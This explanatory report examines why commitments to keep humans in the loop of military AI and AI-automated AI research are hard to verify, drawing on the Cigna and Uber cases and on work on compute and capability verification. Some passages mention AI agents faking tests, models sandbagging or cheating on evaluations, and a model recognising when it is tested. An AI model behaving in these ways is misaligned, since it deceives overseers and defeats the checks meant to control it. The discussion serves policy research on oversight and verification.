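# Why commitments to keep humans in the loop are hard to verify

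## The promise to keep a human in the loop, and what it would mean to check it

"Human in the loop" usually means that an AI system's action does not take effect until a person approves it. For example, an officer confirms a target before a drone fires, or an engineer reads AI-written code before it runs. Most organisations that work this way do so for their own reasons, such as catching mistakes or satisfying a regulator. But states and companies that compete in AI can also promise one another to keep people in charge of certain decisions as long as the others do. Governments and scientists have already made or proposed promises of roughly this kind for nuclear weapons, the use of force in general, and AI systems that build other AI systems. Unlike an internal rule, a promise to a rival requires some way for the rival to tell whether it still holds.

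### Why rivals would promise it

Keeping people in the loop is slow and costs money. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this was speeding up its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put the AI-written share of their new code at 75% or more, and it quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if reviewers cannot keep up. It also quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who thought that people there were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Armed forces face the same pressure for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of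 military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does.

Human review causes delay, but it can catch half-finished work, faked tests or destructive actions in AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in the code that trains a model can pass into the model itself. Someone would then have to notice the flaw and retrain the model to remove it.

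The saving from dropping human reviewers and the risk of doing so can together create a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in game theory of parties who each gain by breaking a bargain that all would rather see kept. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies the term to the race to build AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If two developers both keep their reviewers, they move at a human pace and know what they are building. If both drop them, they speed up, but neither gains on the other and both depend on code that nobody has read. Each would prefer that both keep their reviewers. But a developer that drops its reviewers while its rival keeps them takes the lead, and one that keeps them while its rival drops them falls behind and still lives with much of the danger. Dropping the reviewers therefore looks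 better whatever the rival does, so both developers drop them and end up worse off than if both had kept them.

Whether the promise matters depends on how a developer ranks the outcomes. A developer that expects code no human has read to wreck its own models will keep its reviewers whatever others do, so it doesn't need a promise from them. One that thinks there is no danger would prefer that everyone race, so it has no reason to sign. The promise matters to developers between these two, who would accept the delay from human review only if others accepted it too.

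Signing a commitment does not remove the temptation to break it, which is why research on AI agreements focuses so much on checking compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see a substantial risk that some party will find a strategic benefit in breaking its word, and conclude that governments should be able to check compliance rather than rely on goodwill. Unchecked promises do sometimes hold. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, observe that states regularly respect the bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban contains compliance measures. These bans are presumably easier to respect because neither weapon decides wars. Gubrud and Altmann say that how much checking a promise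 needs depends partly on the military significance of what the parties give up. A faster route to the next AI model could be worth much more to them than either of these weapons.

### Promises and proposals so far

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The statement does not mention AI that might sift warning data or suggest targets before that decision, and the readout contains no provision for checking. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*.

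Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the sentence as a basic principle to build on. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said the two countries had never made such a statement before. He also said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to an AI, so by his account the promise was not to do something that neither side was about to do. He said he had no assurance that the next administration would carry the agreement forward.

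The next administration took up the theme in broader and less precise terms. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Those are different promises, and a person can be "involved" in a decision without having the power to refuse it. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, so anyone who wanted to check compliance would first need an agreed text. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported that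 Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI stays under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Scientists have gone further on AI development itself. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed a set of "red lines". The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". To check this, it calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and for an international audit of whether each country's rules meet a global standard. Countries whose rules meet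 the standard would be rewarded with access to world markets.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. These computer scientists are eminent, but they cannot bind a government or a company. The register they proposed can show that a training run exists, and the audits can show that a country has suitable laws, but neither would establish that a person approved a particular step, as the signatories asked. A later document, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that an international body could in time use verification methods to enforce each country's safety rules.

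Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons come closest to checking the human decision itself. Under the convention that Gubrud and Altmann sketch, an accountable person must select the target and decide to engage each time a robotic weapon uses force, with a narrow exception for defence against incoming fire when a human has no time to respond. Each state would keep a tamper-evident record of every engagement and produce it if a treaty body had grounds for suspicion. Governments are far from agreeing to anything this specific. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it will be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the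 Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding one.

### Five firms

A hypothetical agreement between companies is easier to think through than nuclear command. Suppose five AI firms each train large models and use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to write and alter the code that trains the next model. They agree that a person must review every change the agents make to that code before it takes effect. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the Beijing red line already requires something close to this, because a lab that means to honour it has to keep people who understand AI-written work and take responsibility for it.

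Under the agreement, each firm keeps a human in the loop. If an agent proposes a new filter for the training data, for example, the change takes effect only if an engineer approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the agent would put the filter into use itself while the engineer watched and could stop it. Both arrangements can involve the same engineer, agent and filter, but when the engineer goes home for the evening, the work stops only if she is in the loop. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception". He placed Anthropic one step below that stage and moving towards it.

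The firms' promise is a commitment, meaning that each firm makes it to the other four on the understanding that they do the same. A firm's own code-review policy doesn't qualify, because the firm can relax it at any time without owing its competitors an explanation.

Verification is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping its commitment. Scher and Thiergart define it similarly, and add that it typically works by detecting violations. To verify the five firms' commitments, an outsider would need a complete list of the changes that agents made, since perfect records for half of them would prove little. The outsider would also need evidence that a person examined each change and that the change did not take effect until that person had responded. The code on the list would have to be the code that trained the model. And the examination would have to involve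 more than a click, because, according to Bodkin and colleagues, approval without comprehension is meaningless.

Honest firms also have a reason to want verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a state that can prove its compliance encourages others to comply and can answer a false accusation. Similarly, a firm that pays for human reviewers would like its rivals to believe it does, since their restraint depends on that belief.

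A firm defects if it breaks the commitment while it is still in force, so openly withdrawing under the agreement's terms is not defection. Defection is secret if the firm does not declare it, and partial if it covers only some of the work. For example, a firm might have its engineers read every change to the main training program but let its agents rewrite the data filters at weekends without anyone reading the changes.

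The detection lag is the time between the start of a defection and the moment the other parties have enough evidence to act on it. Suppose the weekend rewriting begins on 1 March. In June a rival notices that the firm's models are improving unusually fast, and on 1 September a former employee hands over the logs. The lag is six months, ending in September rather than June, because a hunch about another firm's rate of progress would not justify the other four firms in abandoning the agreement.

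### The argument in steps

The case that such commitments are hard to verify, and therefore hard to enforce, runs like this:

1. Oversight is hard to measure. Oversight means understanding what an AI system is doing and using that understanding to control it. An inspector can count computer chips and the hours they run, but has no similar unit for how well an engineer understood a change.
2. A firm can switch it off and on again. Whether an agent waits for approval is a setting in software, and a firm could restore the approval step before an inspection.
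3. It happens out of sight. The review takes place on the firm's own machines, between its own staff and models that it may not have released.
4. Cheating can be partial. A firm can keep real reviewers on most of the work, show those reviews to anyone who asks, and take its advantage from the remainder.
5. Therefore detection is slow.
6. Therefore threats of retaliation are weak. If the other firms follow a trigger strategy, keeping their own reviewers until they detect a defection and dropping them afterwards, the defector enjoys its advantage for the whole of the detection lag before it pays anything.

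The following sections test each premise and the steps from the premises to the conclusions, which need further support. Detection is slow only if nothing outside the review process exposes the defector, and a firm of several thousand people could leak the secret in other ways. Whether slow detection weakens retaliation depends on how much the defector gains before the others catch it. If unreviewed agents save a firm two weeks of work over six months, its rivals lose little by finding out late. But rivals may not catch up with a firm whose agents have put it a full model generation ahead, even if they drop their own reviewers as soon as they find out.

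## What counts as human oversight

The five firms promised that a person would review every change that AI agents make to the training code, but they could easily mean different things by "review". One firm might have an engineer click a button before the change takes effect, while another might have an engineer read the code and question the agent about it. Unless the firms first agree on a definition, an inspector won't know what to look for and can't compare their records, and a firm accused of breaking the promise can reply that it understood the word differently.

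### Four meanings of the promise

A promise to keep people in charge of AI work could refer to any of these:

- **Permission:** must a person approve the change before it takes effect?
- **Attention:** how long does that person look at it?
- **Understanding:** could she explain what the change does?
- **Power:** can she refuse it without a penalty, such as a smaller bonus or a reprimand for holding up the work?

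A firm can satisfy one of these and fail the rest. Suppose agents at each of the five firms write a new filter for the training data. Firm A has only permission. Its software blocks the filter until an engineer approves it, but she clears several hundred changes a day in batches, cannot say what most of them do, and knows that her manager ranks engineers by how short they keep their queues.

At Firm B, an engineer spends twenty minutes looking at the filter, but it is already running, she doesn't know the method behind it, and she can't stop it. Firm C employs the researcher who designed the whole data system. She could explain the filter at once, but nobody shows it to her until the model is finished. Firm D lets any employee halt any change and has never punished anyone for doing so. However, its agents need no approval, and nobody there watches them or knows enough to tell which changes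 to halt. Only Firm E has an engineer who must approve the filter, takes the time to study it, understands it and can safely reject it.

All five firms could say with some honesty that people oversee their AI development. Firm A is the most troublesome for an inspector because its oversight is nominal. A person gives formal approval but lacks the time, information or power to decide otherwise. This requires very little from the firm, and its log of approvals can look just like Firm E's.

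The four meanings also differ in the evidence they leave behind. An inspector can read a permission setting on a screen, and timestamps give some evidence of attention. To check understanding, somebody has to question the engineer. Power is harder still to verify, because it depends on what would happen if she refused a change. A year without refusals at a firm could mean that the agents did good work or that the engineers learned not to object.

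### How much oversight the work needs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful definitions for AI development. It defines oversight as a combination of understanding and informed control, so oversight is partly a state of knowledge and partly an activity. Firm C's researcher has only the knowledge, and Firm A's engineer only goes through the activity.

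Chan and colleagues then separate three quantities. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is how much actually takes place. They care most about the *oversight gap*:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity does not appear in the subtraction because a firm can have it and leave it unused, whether to save money or through negligence.

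Suppose oversight could be measured in hours of competent review. In January, a firm's AI agents produce work that needs 1,000 hours of review a week. Its engineers could provide 1,200 hours but actually provide 900, leaving a shortfall of 100. By June, the agents produce three times as much work and the engineers still provide 900 hours. The shortfall is now 2,100 hours, although the firm has not dismissed any reviewers or changed any rules.

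Nobody has such a unit, and Chan and colleagues do not propose one. They also don't say how much oversight a firm ought to have, because people weigh safety against cost and speed differently. They look only at what would raise or lower demand for oversight. Five firms writing an agreement, however, have to put some level of oversight in the text.

The right level of oversight would also change over time. Chan and colleagues expect automation to narrow the gap in some ways and widen it in others. More capable AI systems might make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the need for oversight. Agents also leave extensive logs, and a firm can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. But agents produce more work for people to check, and their results may be harder to follow. Engineers who no longer write code themselves may lose the detailed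 knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it.

Firms could promise a fixed number of human reviewers or review hours, but a firm can keep that promise while the gap widens between the oversight its agents need and the oversight they get. If firms instead promise to keep the gap closed, they have to agree on how much oversight each firm's agents need, which depends on how error-prone or dangerous the agents are. A firm that trusts its own models will give a low estimate, quite possibly in good faith.

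### What the reviewer can change

Human involvement can also be defined by what difference the person can make to the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a procedure that can put a question to an outside source and continue from the answer. In the paper, the AI system and the process around it are the machine, and the human is the oracle.

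They call a question to the human a "real query" only if the process can branch on the answer and can still end in more than one output. Stopping the machine altogether doesn't count as an output. This gives three classes of arrangement:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine puts no real queries to the person. She can stop it, but if she doesn't, it produces the same result whoever she is. In mathematical terms, the machine computes a total function, one that gives an output for every input, without her.
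- **Endpoint action:** the machine puts exactly one real query, at the end, and her answer is the output. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine puts more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the work passes back and forth between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the classes with a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is doing trivial monitoring. If she chooses among several routes, she performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, she might say that she wants to visit her sibling, answer questions about dates and luggage, and receive a suggestion to take the train.

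By this standard, the five firms have promised very little. An engineer who can only approve or reject a data filter is doing trivial monitoring, even if she reads every line of it. Choosing among several filters would be an endpoint action. Asking the agent why the filter removes medical texts and sending the filter back for changes would be an involved interaction.

The classes also don't correspond to the usual terms. Chiodo and colleagues treat trivial monitoring as having a human *on* the loop, because the person can only stop the process. Under the more common definition, an engineer who must approve the change before it goes ahead is *in* the loop. The same engineer would therefore satisfy an agreement requiring a human in the loop under one reasonable set of definitions but not the other.

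"Trivial" is perhaps too harsh a word for the right to say no. When the decision is whether to fire a weapon or start a training run, the choice to approve or refuse covers most of what matters, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a human gatekeeper at the end of a process may be crucial to safety. Their classes also describe what an arrangement allows, which can differ from how people use it. For example, a bored engineer can click through twenty rounds of an involved interaction without thinking about any of them.

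Still, they have a good reason to prefer involved interaction, since it gives the person more chances to notice a problem before the work is finished. They concede that the more often the process branches on human input, the harder it is to predict or to explain afterwards. An inspector can read an approval in one line of a log, but to judge an involved interaction she would have to follow the whole exchange and work out which of the engineer's remarks made a difference.

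### Attempts to measure it

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Some, such as how a company divides its computing power among activities, track automation but don't directly measure oversight. Four others are closely relevant to what an inspector would want to know. Chan and colleagues intended the metrics for companies and policymakers who want to understand what is happening, so most of them depend on the company reporting honestly.

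The simplest record is a *permission list*, which states whether an AI system may act alone or needs human approval for each kind of action, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Any company that uses agents has to make these decisions anyway, so compiling the list takes little extra work. But Chan and colleagues warn that practice can differ from the list, since managers may grant exceptions freely and approval may be perfunctory. They treat the list as a sign of oversight *demand*, not as a measure of oversight achieved, because the more an AI system may do alone, the more oversight it may need.

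*Researcher time allocation* is meant to measure attention. Software would classify the activity on researchers' screens, and the company would report the share of time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI-generated work. Chan and colleagues note that time spent is a poor guide to quality and that the software cannot measure mental effort. It also misses the time an engineer spends thinking about a problem on her way home. The figures they suggest reporting are averages, so if engineers spend a third of their week on review, they could be reviewing everything with moderate care, or half of the work very thoroughly and the other half not at all.

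Chan and colleagues suggest a *survey on high-stakes decisions*, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power among teams. The questions would cover whether an AI system produced the options, wrote the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what oversight people exercised over it. The answers would reveal more about what people contributed than a record of approval does, because a manager who picks one of three plans may be choosing from a list that an AI system wrote. But the answers are subjective, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have a reputational incentive to understate AI's role. The company must also decide which decisions count as high-stakes.

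In an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, the company samples AI-generated work, records whether and how people reviewed it, and then tracks what defects are found, how serious they are, and when they are found. If reviewed work has as many serious defects as unreviewed work, the reviews are probably achieving little, unless the company sent its riskiest work for review.

This is the most informative of the four metrics, and Chan and colleagues rate it as the one that takes the most effort. Errors in code are fairly easy to define, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in research, and the defect may surface long afterwards. Companies may also define human review differently. If Firm A counts a quick glance as a review and Firm E counts only a detailed audit, Firm A could report that people reviewed 100% of its changes and Firm E that they reviewed 90%, which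 would make Firm A look more careful.

None of these metrics measures whether a reviewer can refuse without penalty. Chan and colleagues do propose testing a company's safeguards by instructing an AI system to sabotage the research and counting how often the company catches it. They class the result as a measure of capacity, because a company that catches sabotage in a planned experiment may be less attentive on an ordinary day.

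Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. This should also make faking harder, since a firm would have to invent time records, survey answers and defect rates that agree with one another. But they accept that, because companies would collect most of the data themselves, outsiders might find it hard to verify, and a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations use standard methods to check the results or collect some of the data.

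### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a case

A person can approve an automated decision without reviewing it, as a case from health insurance shows. Many American states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx. Its algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

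Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained the figure from Cigna's corporate documents, including a spreadsheet of the cases each doctor had handled, and also interviewed former staff. By then Cigna had used the system for more than a decade. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created it, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. He said that requiring doctors to review them would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

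Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company would not answer further questions about the process and did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Its denial leaves some doubt about ProPublica's account, but the company's own spreadsheet and several former employees, including the man who led the system's design, support it.

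On that account, Cigna met the condition of permission but not those of attention and understanding. A doctor signed every denial, but she spent about a second on each case without the patient file, so she could not have known much about it. It is less certain whether the doctors had the power to refuse. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, later alleged that the speed of review influenced raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work.

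The process looked like medical review from the outside. Nick van Terheyden, a patient who is also a physician, received a letter with Dopke's signature refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. He suspected from its vague wording that she had not taken much care, but he couldn't tell from the letter how long she had spent on his case. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal before an independent reviewer overturned it. The reviewer could establish that the decision was wrong, but it took the company's internal records to show how little time its doctors spent on such decisions.

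### Uber: a "purely symbolic act"

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Four drivers invoked this right in an Amsterdam court after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud.

Uber replied that its software detected possible fraud and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision in each case. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that the company's protocols required these employees to weigh other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. On paper, this is considerably more oversight than Cigna's doctors provided.

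On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the lower court on this point, holding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer. The standard behind this phrase comes from the EU guidelines on the GDPR. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the ruling, that human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This covers power and at least part of understanding, so the law already recognises that approval alone is not enough.

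The court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was more than symbolic, without establishing what they had actually done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, contacted a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation. Uber lost because it had to prove meaningful review and could not. If the drivers had been required to prove that the review was empty, they might well have lost, because they could not see what went on in Kraków. The parties to an AI agreement would also have to choose who must prove what. An honest firm with poor records may fail if it has to prove that its oversight is real, but if its accusers have to prove that the oversight is nominal, they will seldom manage it without help from inside the firm.

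The court reached a different conclusion about one of the four drivers. It was undisputed that Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview doesn't show that the employee could have overruled the software, but it does mean that someone outside the company can confirm the contact took place. Insurance patients and drivers can at least report what happened to them, but an engineer's approval of a new data filter involves no one outside the firm who could report on it.

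Uber later faced a simpler charge over different deactivations. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined it about €825 million for automatically blocking drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated in the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, so even the claim that no human was involved can be disputed.

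### Would a precise rule solve this?

One could object that this shows only the danger of vague promises. When a concept is hard to measure, lawmakers regulate something easier to measure. Speed limits don't measure careful driving, but police can enforce them, and they make roads safer. The five firms could likewise drop the word "oversight" and agree that a named engineer must spend at least ten minutes on each change before approving it.

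A minimum review time would make nominal oversight much less profitable. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim would breach any sensible minimum, however the company defined "review". At ten minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 50,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for well over 100 doctors. A firm that has to pay for that time anyway has less reason to stop reviewers from using it properly.

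A rule that engineers must spend at least ten minutes reviewing each change measures only how long the change stays open on a screen. An engineer could comply by opening it and going to lunch, while one who had thought about the problem all weekend would break the rule by approving it in two minutes. Ten minutes may also be too long for a corrected spelling mistake and far too short for 5,000 lines of new code. If firms applied the same minimum to every change, their agents could bundle fifty small changes into one and avoid about eight hours of review. Firms could scale the minimum to the length of the code, but length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a single altered line can matter more than a thousand routine ones.

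Naming the approver tells an inspector whom to question, and an engineer who must put her name to a change has a personal reason to look at it. She also has a reason to complain, perhaps to outsiders, if her employer gives her no time to review it. But the person accountable for a decision may not be the one who made it. Cigna's denial letters, for example, carried doctors' signatures. Chiodo and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a faulty AI system and so helps to keep it in use. A firm could fill the approver's role with a junior employee who lacks both the knowledge and the standing to refuse anything.

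The firms could add rules to ensure that reviewers understand the work and have the power to refuse it. They might require a written reason for each approval, although an AI system could draft the reasons as easily as the code. They might forbid managers to penalise a refusal, but a penalty would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary disappointing pay review. A minimum refusal rate would be even worse, because an agent could supply bad changes for the engineers to reject. Testing whether reviewers can explain the work, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, measures understanding more directly, but it requires skilled examiners and can cover only a sample.

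Together, such rules would catch the crudest forms of nominal oversight and make the others harder to keep up. They would also give the firms a common text to cite when one of them has to justify an accusation. But the rules would also change what the firms had promised. Under a ten-minute rule, a firm whose engineers spend ten minutes staring at code they don't understand has kept its commitment, and its rivals have no grounds for complaint even if they know exactly what it is doing.

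The firms would also need to revise the numbers regularly. Ten minutes might be enough for the agents in use when they signed, but agents that write longer and stranger code will need more time. Any firm that wanted to move faster could then keep the old figure by refusing to agree to a new one.

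## Why compute and capability limits are easier to check, and whether they can stand in for oversight

Instead of defining oversight, the five firms could agree to limit their compute, the processing power that trains or runs AI systems, or to build no model above a certain level of ability. Much of the research on checking AI agreements concerns limits like these, because an inspector can count chips and test models without knowing what anyone at the firm was thinking. But neither limit requires human oversight, so the firms would still have to ask whether limiting AI systems keeps humans in charge of them.

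### Counting chips and hours

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the largest sites that house them are hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the firm has accurately declared its uses of large-scale compute, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres.

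Suppose an inspector counts 100,000 chips at one of the five firms. Over a 30-day month, those chips can provide 72 million chip-hours. The firm's register lists 50 million for serving customers, 15 million for a permitted training run and 4 million for tests, which leaves 3 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run would take 40 million chip-hours, the firm can't have fitted it into that month. Even if it misused all 3 million unexplained chip-hours every month, it would need more than a year. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

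A firm could falsify the register, for example by listing a forbidden training run as customer service. To catch this, inspectors could rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the result matches the firm's report. They could also compare the register with the site's power use or with the data passing between its chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest making some cheating physically impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. If inspectors connected the chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups, the firm could serve customers efficiently but could not easily train a large model.

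To find undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Searching for buildings is harder because one training run can be split across many smaller sites. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also exchange signals with servers around the world to establish their location, since a quick reply shows that a chip is near the server. This would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to fake the replies. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and public information useful supplements but less robust than their main methods.

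### How much of this works today

It would be unfair to compare oversight as firms practise it now with compute verification as its designers hope it will become. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself:

- security features built into the chips, which record what they run
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
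- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Whistleblowing and interviews are simple and have precedents, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until much more research and construction has been done.

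Each technical layer has its own difficulties. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but a country may not trust the company that supplied the chips, and insecure ones might need replacing. Engineers could add network taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Sensors would probably require separate, trusted computers to analyse the readings. Someone also still has to develop tests for code and data that a firm has designed to fool a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues think they have a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But their working paper has not had formal peer review, and it would take much more work to turn those answers into devices that have survived an attack by a hostile government.

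Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the methods they describe need years of research. They estimate that in less than two years, engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor that sits alongside existing chips. They are more optimistic about physical access, because inspectors can count chips and install cameras without waiting for new technology. In 2026 governments were still preparing for verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose developing verification technology faster. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, recommends that the United States and China use their talks on AI to prepare verification measures.

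The verification layers closest to ready do not depend on chips, which weakens the contrast between compute and oversight. An employee can report that her colleagues approve changes without reading them as easily as she can report a hidden training run, and an interviewer can ask about either. An agreement signed this year would rely heavily on such testimony, whether it limited compute or required human oversight.

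Still, testimony is more useful when it leads to something physical. If an employee reports a secret data centre, inspectors can go there and look for the chips. Her claim that reviewers didn't understand what they approved is harder to settle, because the firm can produce reviewers who say they did. Compute verification also faces known engineering problems that money and time might solve, whereas it is hard to say what an instrument for verifying oversight would record.

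### Testing the same model twice

A trained model is a file of numbers, usually called weights, and the code that runs it. A firm can keep a copy for someone else to test a week or a year later. For example, if the five firms promise not to build a model that can carry out certain kinds of cyberattack, an outside tester can give their models the relevant tasks, and a second tester can repeat the test.

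Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing a model. The tester has to be sure that the firm has handed over the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the tests have to measure what they are supposed to measure. Chips with a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved, known as a trusted execution environment, might solve the first two. The tester never sees the weights, and the chip can confirm that they match those of the model the firm actually uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and they describe the science of evaluation as at an early stage.

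Whether a model complies with a capability limit can depend on how the test is scored. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives a lower figure than counting them as successes. If the five firms had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would have complied under one scoring rule and broken the agreement under the other two.

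Chan and colleagues note that scores can also change with how testers set up a task and which software tools they give the model. A firm could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, AI Futures Project considers this detectable because evaluators could give the model extra training on the relevant tasks to bring out its hidden ability, and automated auditors could search the firm's work for signs of sandbagging.

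A model may behave differently during a test even if nobody trained it to. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A test score therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, so it is easier to prove that a firm has broken a capability limit than that it has kept one.

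The parties can still address these problems by agreeing in advance on how to score cheating and by running the model again if they disagree about a result. They can't rerun a past human review, such as an engineer's review of a data filter last March.

### The three promises side by side

The times in the last row are rough estimates, and they assume that a firm already has the staff and equipment it needs.

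| | Compute limit | Capability limit | Commitment to human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What an inspector observes** | Chips, hours of use and declared jobs | Performance on agreed tasks | Approvals, review times and engineers' answers to questions |
| **Physical trace** | Chips, buildings and power use | The stored model | Very little beyond log entries |
| **Repeatability** | High: count the chips again or re-run part of a job | Fairly high: test the same model again, with the same setup and scoring | Low: question the engineer again, but not at the moment she approved the change |
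| **Whether the past can be reconstructed** | Largely, if the firm kept its records and intermediate models | Largely, if the firm kept the model | Approvals usually, attention in part, understanding hardly at all |
| **Time needed to reverse compliance** | Months for a large training run, longer if the firm must build a site | Weeks or months of further training, sometimes less with better tools | Minutes to remove an approval step |

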